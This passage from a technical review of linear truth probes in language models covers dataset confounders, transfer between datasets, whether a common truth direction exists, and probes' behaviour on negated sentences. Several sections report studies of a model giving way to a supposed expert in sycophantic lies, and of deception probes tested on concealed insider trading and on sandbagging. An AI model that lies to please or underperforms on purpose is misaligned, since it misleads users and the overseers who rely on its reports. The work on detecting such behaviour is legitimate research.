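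It did better at picking the right answer from a question's four options, with 61% accuracy (chance is 25%). This task is easier because it only compares answers to the same question, whereas AUROC also compares the right answer to one question with wrong answers to others. Its AUROC is close to Cheang and colleagues' 0.69 and Cho and colleagues' 0.688 by coincidence, since the three studies used different models, data and probes.

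Armstrong and colleagues also tried the direction on the model's own answers. They had the model write five answers to each trivia question and kept the one that scored highest along the direction. This answer was correct 35.3% of the time, slightly less often than the model's default answer (36.0%). Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have reached 46.7%. They attribute this to the format, because the direction came from short exam answers and the model wrote longer ones. That is plausible but untested, and the questions also came from a new dataset. The result also fits the idea that a model's own errors are harder to detect than errors in answers it is given.

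Pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question keeps topic and difficulty the same for both, so a probe can't succeed by recognising hard questions. With the model's own answers, each question usually contributes only one answer, so a probe can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, which is why page views did so well in Cheang and colleagues' experiment. Using the model's own answers does, however, remove a different confounder that pairing leaves in.

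### Clues in the wording

Wrong answers supplied by a dataset can also differ from right ones in style. If a dataset tests knowledge, a probe should work better on a model that knows more. We can check this by comparing Cho and colleagues' results for Qwen2-7B with those for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that knows very little. They trained and tested a separate probe for each model and dataset.

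| Dataset | AUROC, GPT-2 | AUROC, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.546 | 0.897 |
| SciQ | 0.579 | 0.953 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.901 |
| FEVER | 0.837 | 0.934 |
| HaluEval | 0.977 | 0.984 |

On CommonsenseQA and SciQ, the GPT-2 probe is near chance and the larger model's probe does much better. On HaluEval the two perform almost equally well, so separating right from wrong answers there seems to require very little knowledge. Another language model wrote HaluEval's wrong answers, so the probes may have learned to recognise that model's style.

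Aiersilan also found that, on HaluEval, a single number describing how widely the last token spreads its attention in the first layer had an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. Each HaluEval question comes with a passage of evidence, and Aiersilan's explanation is that attention focuses on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer comes too early for the model to have processed much of the passage's meaning, so overlapping words or some other surface feature seems a likelier cause. Under either explanation, the AUROC of 0.998 on HaluEval is poor evidence of a general signal for correctness.

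TruthfulQA is a better test, though Cho and colleagues go too far when they say they have ruled out the wording of the answers there. A probe that used only length scored 0.54, so length is an unlikely explanation. For other features of wording, they relied on a paraphrase test, in which their probe still reached 0.926 on new questions. But the paraphrases only put phrases such as "To be precise" in front of the original answer, so any telltale words in the answer itself were still there. In GPT-2, they also found that the internal features most associated with wrong answers included hedging language, while those most associated with right answers included names and numbers.

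The train-test split can also inflate scores. Aiersilan assigned items at random within each class and describes no step to keep items about the same fact on the same side of the split. The synthetic dataset has 400 items but only 78 underlying facts, so nearly every fact in the test set must also have appeared in training. An AUROC of 1.000 may then show only that the probe memorized which answers were right.

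Having the same question in both the training and test sets matters much less on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split and still got 0.91 to 0.97 for models of at least a billion parameters, no lower than Aiersilan's scores. If a question appears with its right answer in the training set and a wrong answer in the test set, memorising the question would make the probe more likely to label the wrong answer as right.

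### Deciding which of a model's answers are wrong

Testing probes on a model's own answers avoids clues introduced by a dataset's makers, but it requires marking those answers as right or wrong. Cho and colleagues had Qwen2-7B answer 300 TruthfulQA questions in its own words, then marked the answers both by matching keywords and by asking a language model. The two methods gave different results so often that the researchers reported no AUROC.

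*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much a detector's score can depend on how answers are marked right or wrong. Many studies use ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and treat low overlap as a sign of error. On 200 answers, chosen to include many that ROUGE and a language model marked differently, agreement with human markers was 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for the language model, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Mistral-7B's answers to a set of real search queries, one detector based on activations had an AUROC of 0.925 with ROUGE marking but 0.678 with language-model marking.

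Answer length explains part of this. ROUGE tends to mark long answers as wrong even when they are right, so a detector that responds only to length appears to detect errors. The detectors in that study were not trained linear probes, but a probe trained on ROUGE labels would probably learn to use length too. Cheang and colleagues largely avoid the problem by asking only for names and dates, which are easy to mark, but this limits them to a narrow range of questions.

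## Do probes trained on one dataset work on another?

Probes often transfer well between datasets, but not always. A probe trained on short factual statements can be almost perfect on statements about an unrelated subject, while one trained on a popular set of trick questions falls close to chance on ordinary questions and summaries. Transfer also breaks down when the model needs intermediate reasoning to determine whether a statement is true, even if the subject stays the same.

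### From one kind of statement to another

In the best-known success, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons that could then classify Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. They trained each probe on a random 80% of one dataset and tested it on all of another, using the activation at the closing full stop. The comparisons cover every ordered pair of numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, once as "x is larger than y" and once as "x is smaller than y". The result held in both LLaMA-2 13B and 70B for probes trained with logistic regression, difference of means and CCS.

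Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences removes a confounder. In the "larger than" sentences, the first number is bigger exactly when the sentence is true, so a probe trained on them alone could learn either property. The relationship reverses in the "smaller than" sentences, so across both sets the size cue matches truth only half the time, and a probe can't rely on it to separate true from false. Marks and Tegmark's plots suggest that this matters in practice. True and false sentences separated in opposite directions in the two sets in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the largest model. Adding the "smaller than" sentences to the training data also raised average accuracy on the other datasets.

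Training on both forms didn't make the direction better for steering, though. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from "larger than" alone moved the model's verdict on false translations 0.71 of the way to "true", while the direction from both forms moved it only 0.26 of the way. The translations are also a favourable test for probes. LLaMA-2-70B gives true translations a much higher probability than false ones (the correlation is 0.95), so a probe that detected likely text would do well on them too.

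Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, changed the logical form of the statements instead of the subject. They trained probes on 70% of a collection of plain statements about six topics, some affirmative and some negated, reading the last token at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the probes on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All four types of probe they tried, three linear and one nonlinear, beat chance on every topic, though they did worse on "or" for three of the six. (Whether probes trained only on affirmative statements worked on negated ones depended on the model.)

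A probe can beat chance on these sentences without detecting whether the whole sentence is true. In Marks and Tegmark's "and" sentences, each half is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, which makes half of the sentences true overall. A probe that detects only whether the second half is true gives its top score to every true sentence and to 41% of the false ones, so its AUROC is 0.79. The facts in Bao and colleagues' test sentences had also appeared in the training statements, so their experiment tests probes on a new sentence form but not on new facts.

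### From statements to questions

Bao and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects. They paired each question with its right answer and one wrong answer. The probes transferred, but Poulis and colleagues note that transfer was weaker to MMLU than to the logical variants. The probes still generally had higher AUROCs on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.

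One likely reason is that the model has learned the facts in the plain statements but not the answers to many of the exam questions. A linear probe trained on those questions has to fit some labels that the activations can't predict. It can do this by memorising them, because there are only about 4,000 training examples and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found much worse transfer in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (they are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who compared probes with queries). They trained a logistic regression probe on LLaMA-2-7B-chat's last-token activations for TruthfulQA, again with supplied answers. The probe was 82.3% accurate on unseen TruthfulQA items but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, which cover short questions, news summaries and choosing the right ending to a story or sentence.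 A difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%.

A more powerful classifier did not solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model to judge TruthfulQA answers, its accuracy fell in much the same way, from 79.5% to 56.5%. Asking the original model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% accuracy on the eight datasets. The model therefore had usable information about these answers, but neither the probe nor the fine-tuned model learned to use it from TruthfulQA. A classifier can do well on TruthfulQA by recognising popular myths, but this is little help in detecting a false summary of a news story.

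They then trained on up to 800 examples from each of 41 datasets and tested on the same eight, which involve three kinds of task absent from the training set. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 69.2% for logistic regression, and reached 70.5% for difference of means. Asking the model, this time mostly with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave 64.8%. A logistic regression probe whose training data also included the eight test datasets reached 79.1%, so more varied training data alone closed about three-fifths of the gap. The number of examples mattered much less, as probes trained on only ten from each dataset did about as well as those trained on up to 800.

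Two of the eight test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, were not entirely new, because the training data included versions of them with the short answers rewritten as full sentences. Leaving those two out barely changes the logistic regression average, which becomes 69.8%. GPT-4 also wrote the wrong answers for four of the test datasets and several of the training ones, so a probe might have learned to recognise its style. But the probe averaged 70.0% on those four test datasets and 68.5% on the other four, so GPT-4's style does not seem to explain the transfer.

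However, that style may well have inflated the 79.1%. On the two summary datasets, where GPT-4 wrote the false summaries, the logistic regression probe's accuracy rose from 64% to 90% and from 81% to 96% once its training data included those datasets. On the other six, the average rose only from 68% to 74%. Some of the apparent loss in transfer is therefore probably a loss of clues peculiar to one dataset rather than of information about truth.

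As with Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, a badly placed threshold may explain more of the fall to 54.4%. Liu and colleagues' probes label anything that scores above zero as true, so if all the scores on a new dataset are well above zero, the probe calls every answer true, even if true answers score higher than false ones. Marks and Tegmark guard against this by centring their data, which requires no labels but works best when about half of the items are true. Near-chance accuracy alone can't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the TruthfulQA hyperplane contains no truth information relevant to some of the other datasets.

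Liu and colleagues' positive result is also weaker evidence for a single truth direction than it might seem. They picked the attention heads that worked best on each training dataset and joined the heads' outputs into one long vector, instead of using one layer's residual stream. The probe takes a weighted sum of that vector's entries, which could combine dozens of narrower signals, each useful for a few kinds of task.

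### Answers the model wrote itself

In the experiments described so far, the researchers supplied the text. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) instead used the answers that four models gave to questions from ten datasets. This makes it harder to decide which token to probe. A short statement is complete only at its last token, but a model asked for the capital of Australia may write "It is Canberra, which lies between Sydney and Melbourne", where the answer comes well before the last token.

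Orgad and colleagues therefore located the exact answer within each response, here "Canberra", and trained probes on the activations at those tokens. These probes generally detected errors better than probes trained on the last token of the response. So some low scores in other studies of models' own answers may reflect the choice of token more than a lack of information in the activations.

Reading a better token did not make the probes general error detectors. They transferred between datasets that require a similar skill, such as recalling facts, but not reliably between datasets that require different skills. They also rarely did better than a baseline that uses only the model's output probabilities. This baseline matters because a probe that only detected the model's confidence would transfer to many datasets without adding any information beyond the output. Orgad and colleagues conclude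 that models encode truthfulness in several ways rather than one universal way.

Their scoring makes transfer look better than it would be in use. For each pair of datasets, they report the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so a probe that scores 0.2 on a new dataset counts as 0.8. This is a fair test of whether the probe separates the two classes, but someone using it to detect errors would need labels from the new dataset to know that its predictions were reversed. The failures across skills are more convincing because they occur even with this generous scoring.

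Bao and colleagues also tested probes they had trained on plain statements on a model's own answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of a set of TriviaQA questions 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were right. A linear probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. These figures imply that it rejected 7% of the right answers and just over a third of the wrong ones. So the probe worked well enough on generated answers to be a useful filter, though it accepted most of the wrong answers.

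### Facts to recall and results to compute

Datasets that require different skills usually differ in subject and wording too, so it's hard to say which difference makes a probe fail. Poulis and colleagues used only statements about city locations and varied the number of steps needed to check them. They trained probes on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. To compare tasks, they used the activations at the full stop in layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

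At that layer, a probe trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" worked well on negated statements and on pairs joined by "and". It also worked on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The model can process such a sentence as two separate facts, without counting, but this shortcut no longer works when the list has five cities. A probe trained on the two-city sentences had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city ones, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city sentences.

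Poulis and colleagues trained and tested separate probes on lists of three and four cities to find where the difficulty begins. The AUROC dropped from about 1.0 to about 0.8 at three cities and hardly changed after that. They caution that longer lists also make longer sentences. But if length were the cause, scores would probably keep falling as cities were added, so the need to count is a better explanation.

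Probes showed a similar decline on arithmetic. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did well on new one-operation equations, much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on equations with three. A probe trained on two-operation equations stayed below 0.65 on three-operation ones. The false equations were wrong by at most 10, so a rough estimate would often not be enough to identify them.

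Probes trained on arithmetic transferred well to statements about cities, which makes it less likely that models represent the truth of recalled facts and computed results separately, as the results above might suggest. The probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the plain, negated and joined statements about cities. When a prompt first asked the model to assess correctness, the probe trained on two-operation equations also averaged 0.96 on the city statements. It transferred better to geography than to slightly harder arithmetic. A simpler explanation for the results is that the easy tasks share a direction, while on the hard ones the activation at the full stop contains little information about whether the statement is true.

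Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's inability to count can't explain the counting failure, because they take the 0.82 as evidence that truth is linearly decodable in the five-city sentences. This may overstate what the model can do. For example, a rough sense of the number would be enough to reject a sentence that says four of the cities are in Germany when only one is. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's answers, so they can't say how often it counts correctly. Still, a probe trained on five-city sentences found a signal that the two-city probe mostly missed.

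The same limit appeared in all four models tested, which have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The tests did not include larger models or models that reason step by step before answering. Such models might be able to count longer lists, and one that wrote out its intermediate results would not have to do all the computation before the full stop.

### Comparing the experiments

The table lists the main results. Percentages are accuracies and decimals are AUROCs.

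| Study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Token read | Training split | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2, 13B and 70B | number comparisons | Spanish translations | full stop | 80% | over 95% |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | plain statements, six topics | "and" and "or" sentences | last | 70% | above 0.5 on every topic |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | plain statements, six topics | model's own TriviaQA answers | last | 70% | share correct rises from 55.3% to 64.1% after filtering |
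| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | TruthfulQA | eight other datasets | last | up to 800 items | 54.4% (82.3% on TruthfulQA) |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 41 datasets | the same eight | last | up to 800 items each | 69.2–70.5% |
| Orgad and colleagues | four models | own answers, one dataset | own answers, another dataset | exact answer | separate test data | transfers within a skill, rarely beats output probabilities |
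| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | two-city lists | five-city lists | full stop | 70% | 0.57 (0.82 if trained on five-city lists) |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | one-operation equations | city statements | full stop | 70% | 0.96 |

The probes that transferred best were all trained on curated data. Marks and Tegmark, for example, chose the wrong country in each false statement about a city according to how often that country appeared in the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. Most natural datasets aren't balanced this way, so a probe trained on one can learn cues that merely correlate with truth.

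Curating the test data seems to matter less than curating the training data. Marks and Tegmark found that the main axis of variation in their city statements also separated true from false in messier collections, one of which labels "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true. Bao and colleagues' comparison on MMLU is the most direct evidence because it used the same model and test questions for both probes. The probe trained on clean statements generally performed better. Comparing Bao and colleagues with Liu and colleagues is less informative because they used different models and measures.

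The difference between reading an answer and writing one can't be the whole explanation either, because the TruthfulQA probe failed on answers that the researchers had supplied. But using a model's own answers does add a difficulty, because a probe can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, as in Cheang and colleagues' work. Signs that a trivia question is obscure don't help much in spotting arithmetic mistakes, which could explain why Orgad and colleagues found good transfer within a skill and poor transfer outside it.

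Some probes may fail to transfer between skills because the tasks differ in difficulty. If a probe trained on trivia does badly on mathematics, the two tasks may have different truth directions, as Azizian and colleagues argue for tasks in general, or they may lie far apart on the spectrum of generality that Ying and colleagues propose. But Poulis and colleagues got a similar failure just by adding more cities to a list of city locations. To separate these explanations, a transfer experiment would need tasks that require different skills but are equally easy for the model.

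## Does failed transfer show that there is no common truth direction?

Failed transfer does not show that there is no common truth direction. A probe can fail on new data because it learned something peculiar to its training data, even if another direction would have worked on both. But the best-known evidence for a common direction is also weak, because it comes from a probe trained on examples of the cases where other probes had failed. Two papers reach opposing conclusions on this question, but their results conflict much less.

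### Opposite conclusions from similar results

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, conclude that models encode truth separately for each task. They had three open models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and had another language model mark the answers. They then trained a linear probe on each dataset to predict whether an answer was right. Their main results use activations from the final layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct at the token that ends the answer.

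The probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) but poorly between most other pairs. Their weight vectors mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which ignore most of the 3,584 numbers in an activation. These did about as well, and most pairs overlapped by less than 15% in the numbers they used. Training on six tasks did not help with the seventh, where the AUROC still dropped substantially. A more elaborate classifier that routes activations among 16 small networks did not help either. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports a similar gap, with an AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains.

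Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose instead that a single model contains truth directions of every degree of generality. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using true and false claims of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They presented each claim as the model's own reply and averaged the activations over the claim's tokens.

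They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics exam questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model switches from its original answer to the expert's, which it did 8.5% of the time. For "expectation-inverted" lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true one counts as a lie.

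Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. Transfer to sycophantic lying was somewhat better in the base model, before chat training. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as that domain's best probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

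The failure on expectation-inverted lying is not surprising, because the labels there are the reverse of statement truth. The failure on sycophantic lying is more surprising, because Ying and colleagues got much the same result when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, which made every lie a wrong answer. A truth probe should have worked on those questions, unless the activations contain little information about whether answers to hard exam questions are true. The probe trained on sycophantic lying could still do well by detecting a conflict between the expert's answer and the model's.

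### Leaving the target task out or putting it in

The two papers base their conclusions on different tests. Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of training, while Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of both kinds of lying. It's less clear whether they also trained it on examples from the three older deception benchmarks they tested it on, but some of the single-domain probes already transferred to those benchmarks.

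Azizian and colleagues got a similar result when they trained one probe on all seven tasks, which performed only slightly worse than seven separate probes. This would count as a general direction by the standard that Ying and colleagues use. By Azizian and colleagues' standard, the failure to transfer to sycophantic lying would count as evidence that models encode sycophantic lying separately.

There is still a real difference between the results, since the five kinds of truth transfer to one another and the seven tasks mostly don't. This may be because the two papers measure different things. Ying and colleagues supplied simple claims about facts the model has almost certainly learned, while Azizian and colleagues had to separate the model's right answers from its mistakes. For this reason, Poulis and colleagues classify the Azizian paper as a study of output truth.

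A small experiment by Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, suggests that this difference alone can make transfer fail. They computed a difference-of-means direction from supplied right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, then applied it to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, about chance, even though the questions came from the same dataset. Ying and colleagues also picked the layer and probe design that transferred best among their kinds of truth, which makes their transfer results somewhat optimistic.

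A probe can fail to transfer even when a perfect common direction exists. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. In task A, true items are at (1, 0.5) and false ones at (−1, −0.5), so a difference-of-means probe has direction (2, 1). In task B, the second number is still 0.5 for true items and −0.5 for false ones, but the first is uniformly random between −1 and 1. The probe from task A has an AUROC of 1 on task A but only 0.72 on task B, because it relies mostly on the first number. The direction (0, 1) separates true from false items perfectly in both tasks.

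Azizian and colleagues ran another test that partly addresses this. For each task, they used its labels to fit a probe that was restricted to weighted sums of the other six tasks' weight vectors. These probes did worse than unrestricted ones, which they call direct evidence that the target task's direction lies outside the span of the others. But the result is evidence only that the *best* direction lies outside that span, because a task can have its own signal in addition to a shared one, and an unrestricted probe would then do better by using both.

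### Measuring the angle between probes

Much of the case for separate encodings rests on ordinary cosine similarity, which for weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ is

$$\cos(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A\cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}.$$

A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so "nearly orthogonal" is a loose description of everything below 0.5. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Two probes can also have a low cosine even though they share a component. Suppose each probe is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and its own vector of length 2, and all three vectors are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the probes is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

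Ying and colleagues identify another problem. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. In their data, the effective number of dimensions is below 200, out of 8,192. A probe's weights on the quiet directions barely affect its scores, but they count fully in the ordinary cosine. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by using $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

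$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Take the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. Now suppose the first number in the activations has a variance of 10, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis cosine is

$$\frac{10\times1\times1+0.01\times3\times(-3)}{10\times1^2+0.01\times3^2}=\frac{9.91}{10.09}\approx0.98.$$

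The two probes rank these activations almost identically, because the number they disagree about hardly varies.

Ying and colleagues compared each transferred probe with the probe trained on the test dataset. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation (R²) in transfer AUROC, and the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98%. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, even for definitional and empirical truth, where transfer reached an AUROC of 0.99. Azizian and colleagues had found a still weaker relationship between ordinary cosine and transfer, with a correlation of 0.59, which corresponds to 35% of the variation.

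The 98% figure is less surprising than it appears, because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The test dataset's own probe is nearly perfect on that data, so any probe whose scores correlate with it will also separate true from false. The measure also can't be used to predict transfer to an unlabeled domain, because it requires a probe trained on that domain. The result does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate encodings. This objection applies to Lee and colleagues, who found cosines of about 0.12 between directions from three datasets and inferred that different types of hallucination have different geometries.

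Even so, the transfer failures are real. Wherever a probe failed in Azizian and colleagues' experiments, its Mahalanobis cosine with the target's own probe would probably have been low.

The sparse probes are also weak evidence against a common truth direction. If several numbers in an activation carry the same signal, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small changes in the training data can affect which one it uses. Lee and colleagues selected the 20 most useful numbers on different portions of the same data and found only four in common. Probes for two different tasks could therefore use mostly different numbers even if the tasks shared a truth signal.

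### Removing directions to see what is left

Instead of comparing probes, researchers can delete a direction from the activations and test what remains. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trains a linear probe with weights $w$ and then replaces every activation $h$ with

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

The old probe now gives every activation the same score. A new probe has to use a direction perpendicular to the old one, and the process repeats until no linear probe beats chance. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 85%.

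Ying and colleagues ran INLP on all their domains together and extracted five perpendicular directions that each worked across the domains. The first was 85% accurate on logical claims and up to 100% accurate elsewhere. They then removed these directions, along with others shared by smaller groups of domains, and trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

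The five general directions show that perpendicular probes can predict the same labels from the same data, but not that the model has more than one truth feature. Suppose a single feature puts true statements at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), with noise of variance 0.01 in the first number and 0.04 in the second. The best linear probe has weights (4, 1) because the first number is less noisy. Removing that direction leaves (1, −4), and a new probe along it still classifies over 99.9% of the statements correctly, so INLP would find two truth directions even though there is only one feature.

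A domain-specific direction, which predicts the labels in one dataset but not in others, could represent truth information peculiar to that domain, but it could also represent a pattern accidentally introduced when the dataset was made. A language model wrote most of the claims, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it may have introduced spurious features.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a one-step method for erasing a label from activations. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that ignores the activations if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. For a true–false label, the method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes their component along the single direction between the two class averages, and undoes the rescaling.

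Ying and colleagues used this method to erase one kind of truth at a time, then retrained their probes. All of them fell to chance on the erased kind, as the theorem guarantees, while probes for the other kinds remained nearly perfect on their own data. This is weak evidence against a common direction, because erasing empirical truth would completely remove logical truth only if the averages of true and false claims differed along exactly the same line for both kinds. Cho and colleagues add that removing one direction is always enough to erase a two-way label, so we can't tell from a successful erasure how many directions the model uses.

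The effect on transfer is more informative. Before the erasure, probes transferred between all five kinds of truth, but afterwards they transferred between only some of the remaining pairs. Some domains therefore seem to share signals that others lack. When Ying and colleagues fitted a model of this sharing, it gave more weight to directions common to three to six domains than to directions common to all of them or specific to one. The model makes the strongly simplifying assumption that a probe's performance is a sum of contributions from separate sets of directions. Still, the result fits the middle of their proposed spectrum better than the fully general end.

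### One feature or several added together?

A probe trained jointly on several domains could succeed even if they share no common feature. Suppose factual claims have activations of (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, and replies to the expert have activations of (0, 1) when honest and (0, −1) when sycophantic. A probe trained on either domain performs at chance on the other, but a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both perfectly. With ten datasets and 8,192 dimensions, a joint probe could easily add up a separate direction for each dataset in the same way.

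Azizian and colleagues found that such sums work in practice. Adding up the weights of their separately trained probes gave about the same AUROCs as training one probe on everything. This doesn't confirm their claim that the directions are nearly orthogonal. They argue that overlapping directions would interfere with each other, but probes that point the same way reinforce each other, and only opposed ones cancel. The result does mean that we can't tell from a joint probe's success whether it uses one feature or several.

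Another reason to doubt that the joint probe in Llama-3.3-70B detects truth is that the same true sentence counts as honest after an ordinary request and as a lie after a request to play a dishonest person. A direction that tracked only truth couldn't classify both cases correctly, so the probe must use something else, which could be a broader notion of honesty or a sum of separate signals. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be superpositions of specific ones, which would also explain why steering along a general direction made the model slightly worse at factual questions.

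Joint training would have been more decisive if it had failed. If no linear probe could fit all the domains, even with many examples from each, there would be no common direction even in the weakest sense.

### What a held-out domain adds

Testing a joint probe on a domain left out of training can rule out the possibility that it only adds up a separate truth signal for each training domain. If a third domain encoded truth in a third number, a probe with weights (1, 1, 0) would give every item in that domain the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. A joint probe that works on a new domain must be using something that domain shares with the old ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of malicious-prompt detectors, describes leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which tests on each dataset in a collection after training on all the others.

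The results of this test are mixed for truth probes. Joint training did not make probes transfer in Azizian and colleagues' experiments, but it helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment with 41 training datasets. Cho and colleagues report larger gains. Their probe on Qwen2-7B averaged 0.660 on three datasets (SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER) when trained only on TruthfulQA, and 0.905 when trained on several datasets excluding the one being tested. For Mistral-7B, the average rose from 0.394 to 0.806. The GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05, perhaps because they have learned too few of the answers.

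This is evidence of a shared signal, but the signal may not be truth. Qwen2-7B's own verdicts on supplied answers were no better than chance on TruthfulQA, but they reach AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on those three datasets. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA is therefore unlikely to learn to detect the model's verdict, while a probe trained on the other datasets could learn it and would then transfer. Testing on a held-out domain cannot rule out a confounder that all the domains share. The verdict would help much less in the experiments of Azizian and colleagues, where the model had chosen every answer itself.

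The choice of held-out domain also affects the results. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of their average because its format is so different and their TruthfulQA probes scored below chance on it (0.18 to 0.47). But a held-out test should include unfamiliar formats. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which probes for users' intent instead of truth, held out each of 29 datasets in turn. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation, so an average over three or even seven held-out datasets could easily mislead.

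A failure on held-out data still has two possible explanations, as in the example with tasks A and B. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a case where the probe had learned the wrong direction. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations during deceptive role-play, and it had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Then they reduced the activations to about 15 of their main axes of variation and retrained on the same role-play data. This raised the AUROCs by 0.22 and 0.23, which brought them close to those of probes trained on the target data.

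The researchers chose the axes using labels from the target datasets, so this is not a fair test of transfer. But it does show that the role-play data could have produced a direction that works elsewhere. They also had a language model choose axes using only descriptions of what each one seemed to represent in the role-play data. That raised the score on insider trading to 0.881, but the score on sandbagging reached only 0.662.

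Whichever explanation is right, someone who uses a probe on an unfamiliar task risks accepting many wrong answers. On held-out tasks, Azizian and colleagues' probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Setting the threshold more cautiously cut the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

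## Why do probes fail on negated sentences, and how much does the layer matter?

Probes trained only on affirmative sentences often fail on negated ones because they rely on a signal whose relation to truth reverses when a sentence contains "not". The layer matters a great deal because this signal dominates in some layers and fades in later ones. In one small Llama model, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities misclassifies almost all of their negations at layer 7 but classifies most of them correctly at layer 25.

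### Adding "not" to the test sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann trained nonlinear classifiers of Azaria and Mitchell's design on activations from LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model with 60 layers. The training sentences covered six topics and were nearly all affirmative. The test sentences were negated statements about a seventh topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and about half were true. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative sentences on the test topic and some negated sentences on a different topic to the training data, and retrained the classifiers.

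| Test topic and layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, layer 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Scientific facts, layer 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Scientific facts, layer 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, layer 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| Companies, layer 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Companies, layer 60 | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

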